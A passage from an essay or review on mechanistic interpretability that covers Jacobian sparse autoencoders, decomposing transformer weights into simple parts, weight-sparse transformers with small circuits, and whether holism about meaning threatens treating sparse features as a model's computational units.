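Training an SAE makes few features active at a time, but it doesn't limit the number of links between features. If 50 features are active before an MLP and 50 after it, there are 2,500 possible links, and each could matter. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) therefore train two SAEs together, one on the MLP's input and one on its output. They penalize the slopes that describe how each output feature responds to each input feature, which favors pairs of dictionaries in which each output feature depends on only a few input features.

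The method made the links much sparser, and the SAEs still preserved the model's performance almost as well. It couldn't make the links as sparse in a model with randomized weights. So the sparsity is partly learned, as one would hope if the model computes in small steps over features. But slopes describe only small changes around one input, and the method still has to choose between dictionaries that explain the activations about equally well.

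### Parts of the weights

All the units so far are states of the model, but one can also look for its operations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training encodes mechanisms in the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them.

The most developed attempt is the Goodfire method that divides up a model's weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts plus a small remainder. Given an input x, each part contributes

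(v · x) u

where v and u are fixed vectors. The part reads one direction and writes another, so it resembles a rule with a condition and an action more than it resembles a symbol. Because the parts and the remainder add up to the original weights, they are pieces of the transformer itself and not of a stand-in.

A matrix can be written as such a sum in infinitely many ways. Training favors sums in which only a few parts are needed on any input. It tests whether the other parts are unneeded by removing them in many combinations, and it searches for the combinations that do the most damage. Testing different combinations catches parts that cancel each other. If one part adds 5 to some direction and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one does, so both count as needed.

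Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They found that the model used about 10,000 parts in total and needed about 205 at each position. The method works on attention as well as MLPs, and many of the attention parts span several heads. Two of these parts together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is", a condition that a graph with fixed attention would leave out.

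The account is far from complete. When the model runs on only the parts marked as needed, its loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12 percent of its training. The guarantee about removals is also limited. A 20-step search for the most damaging combination of supposedly unneeded parts changed the model's predictions moderately, and a 160-step search changed them greatly, though Bushnaq and colleagues note that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable. Some parts also still seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether their input was positive or negative.

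With each method's standard training, the weight parts balanced accuracy and sparsity better than transcoders did. That advantage disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues gave the methods matching objectives, although the weight parts still held up better when the evaluation differed from the training. So there is more reason to think that the weight parts belong to the model than that transcoder features do, but it isn't yet clear that the weight parts describe the model more simply.

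### Building a model with few weights

OpenAI researchers took the opposite approach in November 2025 and changed the model so that its own units would be easier to follow. Gao and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers while forcing nearly all of the weights to be zero. Each neuron could then have only a few connections. (The five-layer Sparse Transformer that Korznikov and colleagues built limits how many neurons are active, not how many weights there are.)

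One of their tasks was to close a string in the programming language Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In one model, the mechanism was small enough to state in full:

1. One neuron in the first layer detects any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
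3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the current position, and the model writes the matching mark.

The model could still do the task with everything but a few connections removed, and it failed without those connections. On a set of such tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar prediction loss.

This is close to a rule over symbols, with individual neurons as the symbols and no learned dictionary in between. It shows that training can produce such rules when connections are scarce. An ordinary transformer doesn't have this constraint and may solve the same task with a mechanism that can't be described as briefly. Weight-sparse models also take far more compute to train than ordinary models of the same ability, so the evidence so far comes from small models.

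### Does a feature's identity depend on all the others?

All of these approaches assume that a model has units we can identify individually. Holists about meaning would doubt this, because they think a word's meaning depends on its relations to many other words. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) explains why language models seem to support holism. These models represent words as points in a space, and a word's nearness to other words captures its meaning.

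Grindrod concludes that the holistic picture of meaning is compatible with sparse features, provided that the features are countable. The two seem to conflict because, if "king" is a combination of features such as *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*, its meaning looks like a sum of parts from a basic vocabulary. If countability requires a definite list of features, seed dependence makes the condition harder to meet, since each SAE trained with a new seed adds some features that the others lack.

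Grindrod's argument is about how words get their meaning, but it suggests an objection to treating features as the causal parts of a model. Perhaps a direction is the "Texas" feature only because "Dallas" features excite it and it excites "say Austin". Changing the rest of the network would then make the same direction a different feature, or not a feature at all, so features would not be independent parts that rules could apply to.

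Long before anyone trained an SAE, Fodor and Ernest Lepore defended the classical side by arguing that holism makes meaning unstable, because holists have no good account of what makes meanings in two different systems similar. Two words can be close together in one space and far apart in another. If a feature's identity depended on all its relations, a little more training would replace every feature in the model, and no rule about "Texas" would hold both before and after. Grindrod and colleagues answer that two spaces capture a word's meaning in the same way to the extent that the word has the same nearest neighbors in both. This makes sameness a matter of degree, which seems right for features too. Gerasimov and colleagues already have to choose how similar two features must be to count as one.

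A classicist can also accept holism about meaning but deny that it matters here. The rule on the tape turns "A&B" into "A" because of the expression's shape, whether "A" gets its meaning by itself or from a whole language. "A" does have its effects only because the machine has certain rules, but Hadley made the same point about all classical symbols, and it isn't a problem for the classicist as long as the rules stay fixed.

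Holism about causes, where the effect of one feature depends on nearly everything else that is active, would count against sparse features as the units of computation, because no short rule could describe what a feature does. Researchers can measure this dependence by counting how many other features they need to predict one feature's effect well. TopK SAEs build in some of it, because their features compete for a fixed number of places. In the ReLU SAEs that Li tested, features switching on or off accounted for only about 5 percent of the change after an intervention, a far smaller share than in the TopK SAEs. At least some of the apparent holism therefore comes from the SAE rather than the model.
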